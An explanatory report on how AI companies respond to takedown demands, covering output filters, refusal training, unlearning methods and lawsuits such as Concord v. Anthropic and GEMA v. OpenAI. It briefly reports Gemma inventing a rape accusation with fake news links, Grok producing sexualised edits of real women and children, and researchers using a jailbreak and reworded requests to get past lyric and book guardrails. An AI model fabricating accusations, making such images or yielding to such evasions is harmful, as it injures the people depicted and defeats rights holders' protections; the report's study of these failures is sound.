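# Unlearning and model editing as takedown remedies for AI-generated harms

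## What a takedown demand asks of a generative model

A takedown demand is a request from a rights holder, or from a person harmed by some content, to make that content unavailable. Websites have dealt with such demands since the late 1990s. Companies that run generative models, which produce text or pictures on request, now receive them too, and are asked to stop their models from generating the content. Nobody has settled what a company must do to comply, because a model contains no file of the content that the company could simply delete.

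Suppose a songwriter gives a chatbot the title of one of their own songs, asks for the chorus, and gets it back word for word. At a minimum, the songwriter can ask that the chatbot stop reproducing the lyric. They can also ask for the lyric to be removed from the model, even if no one would ever see it again. They may also want money and an account of how the company used the lyric. In a similar real case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, got ChatGPT to reproduce nine lyrics, some exactly and some with slight changes. Meese (2025) recounts in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the prompts were as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". GEMA won at first instance in November 2025, and the case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the dispute as pending at the higher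 court.

### Notice and takedown for hosted files

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the American takedown procedure for files on a website. A copyright owner sends the site a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, with enough detail for the site to find the copy, often a web address. The site must take the copy down quickly and tell the user who uploaded it. That user can reply with a counter-notice, a formal statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The site must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court. In exchange, the site gets a safe harbour, which means it owes no damages for its users' infringements. Taking part is voluntary, but a site that ignores notices loses that protection.

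Almost none of this fits the songwriter's case. The songwriter has no address to put in the notice. No user uploaded the chorus, so the company has nobody to inform and nobody has an obvious reason to file a counter-notice. The safe harbour covers what users do, but the developer chose the training data. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) used "takedown" to mean anything a developer does after training to keep a model from producing text too similar to a listed work. They noted that the term has no formal legal meaning in this context, and that most countries did not yet oblige developers to honour such requests.

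### Where the lyric is

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains to lawyers how a language model works. The model is a network of simple computing nodes, and its parameters are the numbers that set how strongly the nodes influence one another. During training, a program works through the training data, an enormous collection of text, and adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Formally, the model is a function *f*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the parameters, that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the calculation repeats.

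The chatbot generates the chorus anew each time, and how reliably it does so depends on the probability it gives each correct token. If the chorus is 50 tokens long and each correct token has a probability of 99 per cent, plain random sampling produces the whole chorus about 60 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token, it produces the chorus roughly once in 200 attempts, and at 50 per cent practically never.

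A model has memorised a training work if someone can reproduce all or a large part of the work from the model's parameters. Regurgitation occurs when that material appears in an output. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish the two because memorisation happens during training and regurgitation happens only later, if at all. A model may have memorised a song's chorus even if no user has asked for it yet.

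The model may also have learned the chorus from many places. A popular lyric turns up on fan pages, in reviews and in forum posts, often with small mistakes. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of them. With a stricter filter that also caught partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Some of the passages that survived deletion were trivial, such as counting sequences that any competent model can continue, but others had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data. The second group matters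 more to the songwriter, because a company could delete the official lyric page, miss a misspelled fan transcription, and end up with a model that can still reproduce the song.

Wei and colleagues treat retrieval separately. Many chatbots search the web or a document store before answering and copy what they find into their working context. If the chorus came in that way, changing the model's parameters will not remove it.

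### Removal and suppression

The songwriter mainly wants the chatbot to stop reciting the lyric and the model to no longer hold it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws a corresponding distinction between suppression and removal. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to reach the user, whether or not the model's parameters still hold it. Removal ends the influence of chosen training data on those parameters.

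Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. If a company only filters the chorus from the model's output, the model itself is unchanged, and a cleverly worded request may still get through. Retraining without the songwriter's lyric sheet counts as removal, but the new model may still piece the chorus together from quotations in other sources. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can produce a phone number that was not in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Suppression also generally requires the company to keep a copy of the chorus, or a classifier trained on it, so that the system can recognise and block it.

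They think complainants often care mainly about suppression. That seems right for a songwriter who is losing sales to free recitations, but it is wrong for one who objects to the company having used the lyric at all, and the company can't always tell from a demand letter which of the two wrote it.

From the outermost layer to the deepest, the company can choose among these remedies:

- An output filter is software around the model that checks a draft answer and blocks or changes it when it matches the lyric.
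- Refusal training is further training that teaches the model to decline requests for the lyric.
- Unlearning changes the trained model so that it behaves as if the lyric had not been in its training set, while model editing makes a small, computed change to the parameters that alters one fact or association.
- Retraining from scratch produces a new model from a dataset without the lyric.
- Withdrawal takes the model out of service, and a court may impose it through disgorgement, an order to give up gains from unlawful conduct, which can include destroying the model.

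Unlearning can be exact or approximate. Exact unlearning retrains every part of the model that the data affected, which guarantees removal. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model without that guarantee. Exact methods usually work only if the developer planned for them before training, which excludes models already in use. Bogen and colleagues observe that most of what researchers call unlearning in generative AI is suppression. When a company tells the songwriter that its model has "unlearned" the song, it may mean only that the song is now harder to extract.

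### Different harms, different remedies

Verbatim copying is the easiest harm to specify, because a text such as a song lyric is fixed and software can compare an output with it. The difficulty is removing the wording without also removing the facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Wei and colleagues therefore say that after a good takedown, a model should no longer reproduce the text of a news article but should still answer questions about the events in it. Similarly, a songwriter can object to a chatbot reciting a chorus but not to it describing what the song is about.

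A demand to remove a recognisable character gives a company no fixed text or single picture to match. Courts ask whether an image is "substantially similar" to protected expression, a test nobody has turned into a formula. It is also unclear what the company should delete. Removing every licensed Spiderman picture leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because people had shared their own holiday photographs from Disney parks. Concept erasure addresses this problem by changing an image model so that a name or description no longer produces a given character, style or person, but it may also damage the model's ability to draw similar characters, such as other cartoon mice.

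A false statement about a person may have no source. Blackburn (2025), a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google in October 2025 about Gemma, its family of small models for developers. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation and supplied links to news stories that did not exist. The letter asked Google to "remove the defamatory material from Gemma" (removal) and to prevent similar output (suppression). *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (Castro, 2025), which defends Google, reports that only the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave the answer, and that it gave nearly the same answer about several Democratic senators. If so, the model was filling in a pattern, not drawing on a document about Blackburn, and deleting data would be pointless. The realistic choices are to make the model decline such questions, to correct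 what it associates with the name, or to offer a better model.

For personal data, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their data. Whether this right covers trained models is still disputed. Removing the data resolves a complaint that the company used it without consent, even if the model can still infer the same facts from what it learned about similar people. But removal may not be enough if the complaint is about exposure. The milder remedy of hiding information has a precedent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the member states, without necessarily requiring it to erase the underlying records.

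Copyright helps least with sexual and likeness imagery. The person in a photograph usually did not take it, and the Copyright Office advises that only the copyright owner can send a section 512 notice, so the person depicted has to rely on privacy, publicity or intimate-image laws. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may be necessary where the training set contains illegal material, above all sexual abuse imagery of children, but not sufficient, since a model can combine an ordinary portrait with what it has learned from other pictures. Suppression is also painful for the victim, as when Facebook invited people to upload their own intimate pictures so that it could recognise and block copies.

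### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All of this assumes that the company still controls the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded it, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The downloaded parameters also don't include filters, which are part of the surrounding system that each new operator has to build. Refusal training does remain in the parameters, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove.

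Gemma is an open-weight family, and Google's response shows the limits of withdrawing a model. Google took Gemma off AI Studio, its website for trying out models, explaining that it had never meant Gemma for consumers or for factual questions. Developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, VentureBeat reported. In a second letter, in November, Blackburn (2025) objected that developers had already built the same parameters into hundreds of applications, which the change to AI Studio did not affect. Blackburn also cited 200 million downloads. Castro replies that this number covers every version and size of Gemma, so it overstates the spread of the one that made the false claim. Blackburn's objection holds for any number of copies. If the songwriter's chatbot ran on an open-weight model, the developer could comply fully and the chorus would still remain on other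 people's machines. The songwriter would have to find and write to each operator.

People disagree about what should count as compliance with a takedown demand. Some think blocking the output is enough, because the harm lies in what people see. Others think the model itself should unlearn the work. A narrower proposal, for false statements and characters, is to edit out the one association and leave everything else alone. The strictest position is that only retraining or withdrawing the model is enough. People who hold these views also disagree about whether a model contains the work, whether unlearning and editing remove it or merely hide it, and whether anyone outside the company could check. They also dispute what the web's long record of abusive takedown notices predicts for models that become open to the same demands.

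## The view that blocking the output is enough

On this view, a company has complied with a takedown demand once users can no longer get the content. Storing a song's lyrics in a model's parameters does no harm by itself, because the songwriter loses a sale or licence fee only when someone reads the lyrics on a screen. Music publishers suing Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, describe part of their loss this way. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), they argue that Claude competes with LyricFind and Musixmatch, which pay to display lyrics. That competition would end if Claude no longer displayed them.

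Filters are also quick. An engineer can add a chorus to a blocklist within hours of receiving a letter, while retraining a large model can take months. If the letter is mistaken, perhaps because the song is out of copyright, the engineer can delete the entry without having changed the model. An output filter also catches a chorus that the chatbot found through a web search, which unlearning cannot do.

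Even a developer that pays for its data needs a way to block outputs. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that licenses posts from Reddit. Some of those posts may copy protected text, and the company may find out only after training the model.

### Who holds the view

The main defenders of this view are developers, who also have the most to gain from it. Opposing the publishers' request for an injunction, Anthropic (2024) told a federal court that it had not designed Claude to output copyrighted material. It said that any lyrics that got through were a "bug" and that new guardrails had made an order about outputs unnecessary. Anthropic argued separately that training on the lyrics was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. If both arguments are right, the publishers can demand only that the output be blocked.

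Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content". The publishers use this remark as an admission against the company in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). Both sides therefore accept that Claude should not recite lyrics, but the publishers argue that stopping it from doing so does not settle the matter, because they also object to the training.

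Other companies act on the same idea without arguing it in court. GitHub offers users of Copilot, its programming assistant, a filter that hides suggestions matching public code. Wei and colleagues report that ChatGPT appeared to combine a similar filter with refusal training.

### How the methods work

A company can intervene at several points between the request for a chorus and the answer. The first is a prompt filter, which compares the request with a list of titles and phrases or passes it to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise requests for protected text. If the filter flags the request, the chatbot doesn't start an answer. Filtering takes little computation, but it depends on the user asking openly. The publishers say that Claude also reproduced lyrics when users asked for a translation, guitar chords, help with homework or a supposedly new song.

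A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. The instructions may prohibit reproducing books, news articles or lyrics. Nothing outside the model enforces them, so the model sometimes fails to follow them.

Refusal training puts a similar rule into the parameters. Trainers pair requests for protected text with answers that decline, and adjust the model until it is likely to decline. They can also show human reviewers two answers and train the model towards the one the reviewers prefer. This second method can instead reward recitation. The publishers allege that reviewers for one of Anthropic's public datasets chose answers with accurate lyrics over answers with inaccurate ones.

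MemFree works while the model is writing. The company first lists every sequence of *n* words or tokens in the protected text. Suppose *n* is five and a protected song contains the words "the harbour lights went out". If the model has written "the harbour lights went" and its most likely next word is "out", the software rejects "out" because it would complete a listed sequence. It then tries the second most likely word, then the third, until one produces no match.

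MemFree stores the list in a Bloom filter to make these checks fast. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. Several hash functions each turn a listed sequence into a number that gives a position in the row, and the software sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a new sequence, it calculates the positions the same way and checks whether every bit there is one. A listed sequence always matches, and an unlisted one occasionally matches by coincidence. A sequence that differs from a listed one by a single letter normally doesn't match.

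Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, steers the model away from the protected text without forbidding particular sequences. The software looks up the blocked passage closest to the request and runs the model twice, once on the user's request and once on the blocked passage. Each candidate word then gets the score

(1 + α) × *a* − α × *b*

where *a* is the model's score for the word given the request, *b* is its score given the blocked passage, and α sets the strength of the correction. Say α is 1. If "out" scores 5 given the request and 6 given the lyric, its adjusted score is 4. If "dark" scores 4 and 1, its adjusted score is 7, so the model now prefers "dark".

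A similarity classifier checks the finished draft. One common design converts the draft into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the draft's list and the stored list for the lyric. A cosine of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and the company blocks any draft that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more paraphrases, but also more unrelated songs about harbours. Copilot's filter compares the text more directly. It checks a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, for a match or near match with public code on GitHub.

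### Why the filter needs the lyric

Blocking a particular work requires keeping some information about it, and the methods differ in how much they keep. R-CAD needs the passage itself, because the model takes it as input. A similarity classifier can store an embedding, and MemFree can store only the bits of its Bloom filter. Nobody can read a lyric directly from those bits, but anyone with access to the filter can test whether a guessed phrase is on the blocklist.

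A songwriter who wants the chorus blocked can send the company the official text. Having to supply the text is harder on someone who wants the company to hold nothing of theirs, such as a person whose private letters leaked. It also means that somebody has to name the works, which later caused problems for the music publishers.

### What CoTaEval found

In 2024, Wei and colleagues built CoTaEval, the first benchmark for these methods. They used CNN news articles and book chapters as the texts, and chat versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one set-up, they placed the protected passage in the model's context, as a web search would. In the other, they trained the smaller model further on the news articles so that it memorised them.

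They gave the model the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures, from the longest identical run of words to similarity in meaning. They combined these measures into a win rate, the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random measure and passage. They also tested whether the model could still answer questions about the blocked articles, and tested its general performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten.

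The results for memorised news articles were as follows.

| Method | Win rate against copying (%) | Answers about blocked articles (out of 100) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takedown | 19.6 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
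| Random noise in word choice | 28.9 | 3.3 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| Strongest of four unlearning methods | 66.2 | 28.3 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

MemFree did almost no damage to the model's usefulness, but it barely reduced copying. It blocks only exact matches, so the model could still reproduce essentially the same article by adding a space or misspelling a word. R-CAD would do worse in practice than its score of 40.5 for factual answers suggests, because that score assumes the software stays inactive on ordinary questions. When it did retrieve the blocked article, the score fell to 5.7. R-CAD also made the model about half as fast. The strongest unlearning method reduced copying most, but it lowered the factual score by almost a third and the conversation score by about half.

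These figures support the claim that filters leave the rest of the model intact, but not the claim that they reliably stop copies. They are also hard to apply to a current chatbot. The win rate only ranks methods against one another, so 54.1 does not mean the system prompt blocked 54 per cent of copies. When the researchers put the news articles in the working context, the system prompt did best on the smaller model, with a win rate of 59.1, but reached only 28.4 on the larger one, where MemFree reached 62.8. The study included no lyrics and did not test blocklists of the size a commercial service would need.

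In the later paper *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get whole books out of four commercial models with their safeguards switched on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the first Harry Potter novel when asked, and the researchers recovered more than two thirds of it nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the entire book, but only after the researchers found a jailbreak, a reworded request that gets around the safeguards. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after about 4 per cent. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the results suggest that blocking works much better at some companies than at others.

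### The cost of wrong flags

A filter can block lawful answers as well as miss infringing ones. Suppose a chatbot produces 10 million outputs, of which 100 infringe, and its filter catches 95 per cent of infringing outputs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. The filter would block 95 infringing outputs and let 5 through. It would also block about 10,000 lawful outputs, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked outputs would infringe.

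Most of the filter's blocks are wrong, even though both percentages look accurate, because infringing outputs are so rare. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one lawful output in 105,000. The company can reduce these errors by running the filter on fewer outputs. Suppose a prompt filter first selects 50,000 outputs about songs, including 90 of the 100 infringing ones. The same output filter then catches about 86 infringing outputs and wrongly blocks about 50 lawful ones. Compared with checking every output, the company misses nine more infringing copies but wrongly blocks almost 10,000 fewer lawful answers.

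Some mistaken blocks do more harm than others. A user who loses one answer can often rephrase the question. The loss is greater when a critic can't quote two lines of a song in a review, or when a block on a personal name, as in ChatGPT, stops answers about everyone who shares it. A filter that checks only the wording can't identify fair use, because that depends on what the user does with the quotation.

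### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The publishers, led by Concord, Universal and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in Tennessee in October 2023 over 500 songs. A month later they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind Anthropic until the case was decided. They wanted Anthropic to keep its guardrails and to stop using their lyrics to train future models. The Tennessee court lacked jurisdiction and sent the case to California, where it came before Judge Eumi Lee.

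The parties settled the first request themselves. Lee approved Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and to apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change the guardrails as long as it does not materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting past the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must investigate and reply in detail, stating when and how it will fix the problem or clearly stating that it won't. The publishers can then go back to Lee, who can enforce the agreement.

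This agreement is about as close as anyone has come to a notice-and-takedown procedure for a language model. The publishers report a failing guardrail, whereas a notice to a website would identify a file. But the agreement doesn't describe the guardrails, set a target for how often they must work or set a fixed deadline for a reply. It also gives users no way to object when the guardrails block something lawful. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and its spokesperson told PYMNTS that the agreement was consistent with the company's existing priorities (*Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*).

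On 25 March 2025, Lee refused the second request, about training. Lee called the request's scope "elusive and poorly defined", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). The publishers had said they were not asking Anthropic to retrain or withdraw existing models. They wanted an order covering all the lyrics they owned or controlled, but, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel explains in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, they could not say how many songs that was or how Anthropic could find out. Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025) also quotes Lee's concern that an order might cover works whose ownership the publishers had not established.

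Lee also found no irreparable harm, which a preliminary injunction requires. The publishers said they were losing control of their works and their reputation, but Lee thought this harm came largely from Claude's outputs, which the parties had already dealt with. The publishers had not shown that training reduced their licence fees from lyric websites, or that money could not make up for such a loss.

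The agreement on outputs weakened the case for an order on training, much as defenders of blocking would predict. But Lee ruled on interim relief, left open whether the training was lawful, and did not decide that blocking is enough.

In October 2025 Lee let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reports that the guardrails supported the argument that the company could have known about such infringement. That reasoning could discourage companies from building safeguards. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that the publishers dropped those claims in April 2026, so the reasoning has had little effect in this case.

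Both sides have since asked Lee to decide the main issues without a trial. The publishers say that Claude reproduced the lyrics of all 499 songs still in the case when their investigators asked for them. They say it still produced some lyrics, including those of "White Christmas" and "Dog Days Are Over", after Anthropic strengthened its guardrails. Anthropic replies that whoever writes the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts. The publishers' examples show that the guardrails let some lyrics through, but not how often this happened with ordinary users.

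Judge Lee heard argument on 21 and 30 October 2026 and has not yet ruled. At the first hearing, Lee said that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At the second, Lee complained of not getting clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A company can't set a filter precisely while the court is still deciding which outputs infringe.

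The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic objected that the complaint contained no examples of infringing output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). On 4 November Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

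### Sora, Grok and the European code

Companies have used blocking for characters and faces too. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. At first, copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear, and users quickly filled the app with famous cartoons. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners finer control, closer to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to living people's faces. Later in October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. In March 2026, the company announced it was closing the Sora app.

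Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, edit photographs of women, and some of children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reporters still got such pictures from Grok, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation later that month. Speed matters more for these victims than for the songwriter, and a block does little for them once the pictures have spread.

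The European Union has written output blocking into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign the copyright chapter promise proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms, name a contact for rights holders and deal with properly supported complaints within a reasonable time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act duties behind it. Like the agreement in *Concord*, the code sets no figure for how well a safeguard must work.

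### Paraphrase, translation, style and downloaded models

Critics object that filters stop only exact copies. The objection is strong against MemFree, as the misspelled news articles showed, but weaker against similarity classifiers, which can recognise a text even when many of its words have been changed. Some of the text that filters miss is also lawful, and blocking every paraphrase of a news article would give the publisher more protection than copyright does.

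Translations of a lyric are harder to block. Copyright generally covers them, but a list of English word sequences will not match a German version. The company can add known translations to the list or use a classifier that compares meaning across languages, but the classifier will wrongly flag more original songs on the same theme.

Copyright does not protect a songwriter's general style, so a filter that lets through a new song in that style is still working as intended. The publishers say that such songs hurt them anyway. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that their lawyer told Lee that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. If this competition turns out to be unlawful, blocking copies of the 499 songs won't remedy it, and the publishers would need payment or an order about training.

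Blocking also does little for someone who objects to the model containing the work at all. In its case against OpenAI, GEMA argued that safeguards on outputs leave the memorised lyrics in the model.

The view is weakest for downloaded models, because whoever runs one can leave out the filter and undo the refusal training. Unlearning would not change existing copies either, but it could improve the next release, whereas a filter on the developer's website would not apply to downloaded copies of that release. Under the European code, developers of open-source models should state in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

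## The view that the model should unlearn the work

On this view, a company that receives the songwriter's letter should change the model itself instead of filtering what it produces. The company does the work once, and the chatbot then runs at its normal speed.

Every later copy of the model carries the change, so a phone maker that licenses the parameters doesn't have to build a filter or even know about the songwriter. Courts may also care about what the parameters hold. GEMA won an order against the music generator Suno (reproduced in Gesetze Bayern, 2026). Part of the order forbids Suno from copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth in Germany by storing them as a model's parameters, which a filter would not prevent.

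Unlearning also takes far less compute than retraining. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, needed about one GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour) of extra training to make a Llama 2 model largely stop producing Harry Potter material. Meta had used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train that model. Even if a careful job took a hundred times as long as theirs, it would use less than a thousandth of the compute needed for a full retraining.

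The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) published a report that treats retraining as an effective way to erase personal data. The report adds that the cost of retraining larger models often makes alternatives necessary, especially when a developer expects many requests. Retraining also requires the original training data. Eldan and Russinovich had only Meta's finished model and the books, not Meta's data. A start-up that built its chatbot on someone else's open-weight model could therefore respond to the songwriter by unlearning, but not by retraining.

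### The regulatory case

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, argue for unlearning as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. They find six possible uses. Unlearning could make a model more accurate by removing mislabelled data, reduce bias, protect confidential training data from extraction, undo the effects of deliberately planted data, curb other harmful outputs, and help with copyright. They want lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a means of compliance, and researchers to fix the technical problems in the way.

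The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for following EU copyright law, under which rights holders can opt out of commercial text and data mining. Suppose the songwriter had opted out and the company trained on the lyric anyway. Marino and colleagues claim only that unlearning can help prevent further breaches, which occur when the model reproduces the lyric for users. They assume it can't cure the original breach, because that happened when the company used the lyric for training. They also report that researchers consider approximate unlearning insufficient for copyright, which may be why developers rely more on prompts and moderation.

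They would judge success by how likely the model is to produce something too similar to the protected work. A good filter could do equally well on that measure. For copyright, their argument is a reason to prefer unlearning to filtering mainly where the model will run outside the developer's control, or where the law treats the parameters themselves as a copy.

### What the unlearned model should match

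The formal goal of unlearning is a model statistically close to one trained without the contested data. Marino and colleagues take their definition from work based on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result.

Let *D* be the training data and *A* the training procedure, so that the original model is *M* = *A*(*D*). The forget set, *D*<sub>f</sub>, contains the data the model should lose, and the retain set, *D*<sub>r</sub>, contains the rest. An unlearning procedure *U* turns the original model into a new one, *U*(*M*; *D*<sub>f</sub>, *D*<sub>r</sub>). The standard of comparison is *A*(*D*<sub>r</sub>), a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

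Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the program reads the data, so two training runs produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. *U* is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if both of these inequalities hold for every event *B*:

Pr[*U*(*M*; *D*<sub>f</sub>, *D*<sub>r</sub>) in *B*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*A*(*D*<sub>r</sub>) in *B*] + δ

Pr[*A*(*D*<sub>r</sub>) in *B*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*U*(*M*; *D*<sub>f</sub>, *D*<sub>r</sub>) in *B*] + δ

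*B* is any property a model might have, such as completing the chorus when given its first line. The number *e* is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference.

If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 2 per cent of models retrained without the lyric would complete the chorus anyway, then at most 3.2 per cent of unlearned models may complete it, since *e*<sup>0.1</sup> is about 1.105. The other inequality sets a minimum of about 0.9 per cent. This minimum keeps unlearned models from being suspiciously bad at this one chorus, which could reveal that the lyric had been in the training data. Marino and colleagues mention this risk by its usual name, the Streisand effect.

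If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Retraining from scratch meets that standard, and so do methods that divide the training data into separate shards beforehand. If either number is above zero, the unlearning is approximate, and ideally the developer could prove how small the two numbers are. In practice, nobody can do this for large language models. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all such proofs concern models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and that they don't carry over directly to generative models. Some methods with proofs require the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries.

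The definition also depends on what the company puts in the forget set. If it lists only the official lyric page, the misspelled fan transcriptions stay in the retain set, and a model retrained on them may still recite the chorus. An unlearned model that recites it just as often would satisfy the definition.

Researchers also disagree about which techniques count as unlearning. Marino and colleagues reserve the term for changes to the model's parameters. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), includes methods that only add instructions or examples to the prompt. Under the survey's usage, a company could say it had unlearned a song without changing the model.

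### How the approximate methods work

Approximate methods train the finished model a little further with a new loss, a number that training is designed to minimize. Below, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to a text *y* after a prompt *x*.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. A language model normally learns by lowering −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*), which makes the correct text more likely. Gradient ascent removes the minus sign and applies the result to the forget set:

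*L*<sub>GA</sub> = average over *D*<sub>f</sub> of log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*)

As the probability of a passage falls from 0.5 to 0.005 and then to 0.00005, its loss falls from −0.7 to −5.3 and then to −9.9. The loss has no minimum, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the passage has become unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon made the model produce gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

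The method also penalises words that have nothing to do with the protected work. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of Harry Potter introducing himself. Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" after "My name is" mostly damages its ability to complete ordinary introductions. The same problem arises with lyrics, because most of their words are ordinary English.

**Gradient difference** adds a term that rewards the model for still predicting the retain set well:

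*L* = *L*<sub>GA</sub> + λ × (average over *D*<sub>r</sub> of −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*))

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. A common variant penalises departures from the original model's predictions on the retain set, even where those predictions were wrong.

**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, changes the forgetting term instead. It derives from a training method that shows a model pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Zhang and colleagues kept only the worse answer, which here is the text to unlearn:

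*L*<sub>NPO</sub> = (2/β) × average over *D*<sub>f</sub> of log(1 + (*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) / *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*))<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As *p*<sub>θ</sub> approaches zero, the loss falls toward zero, its lower bound.

NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it multiplies the push for each passage by a weight:

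*W* = 2*p*<sub>θ</sub><sup>β</sup> / (*p*<sub>θ</sub><sup>β</sup> + *p*<sub>ref</sub><sup>β</sup>)

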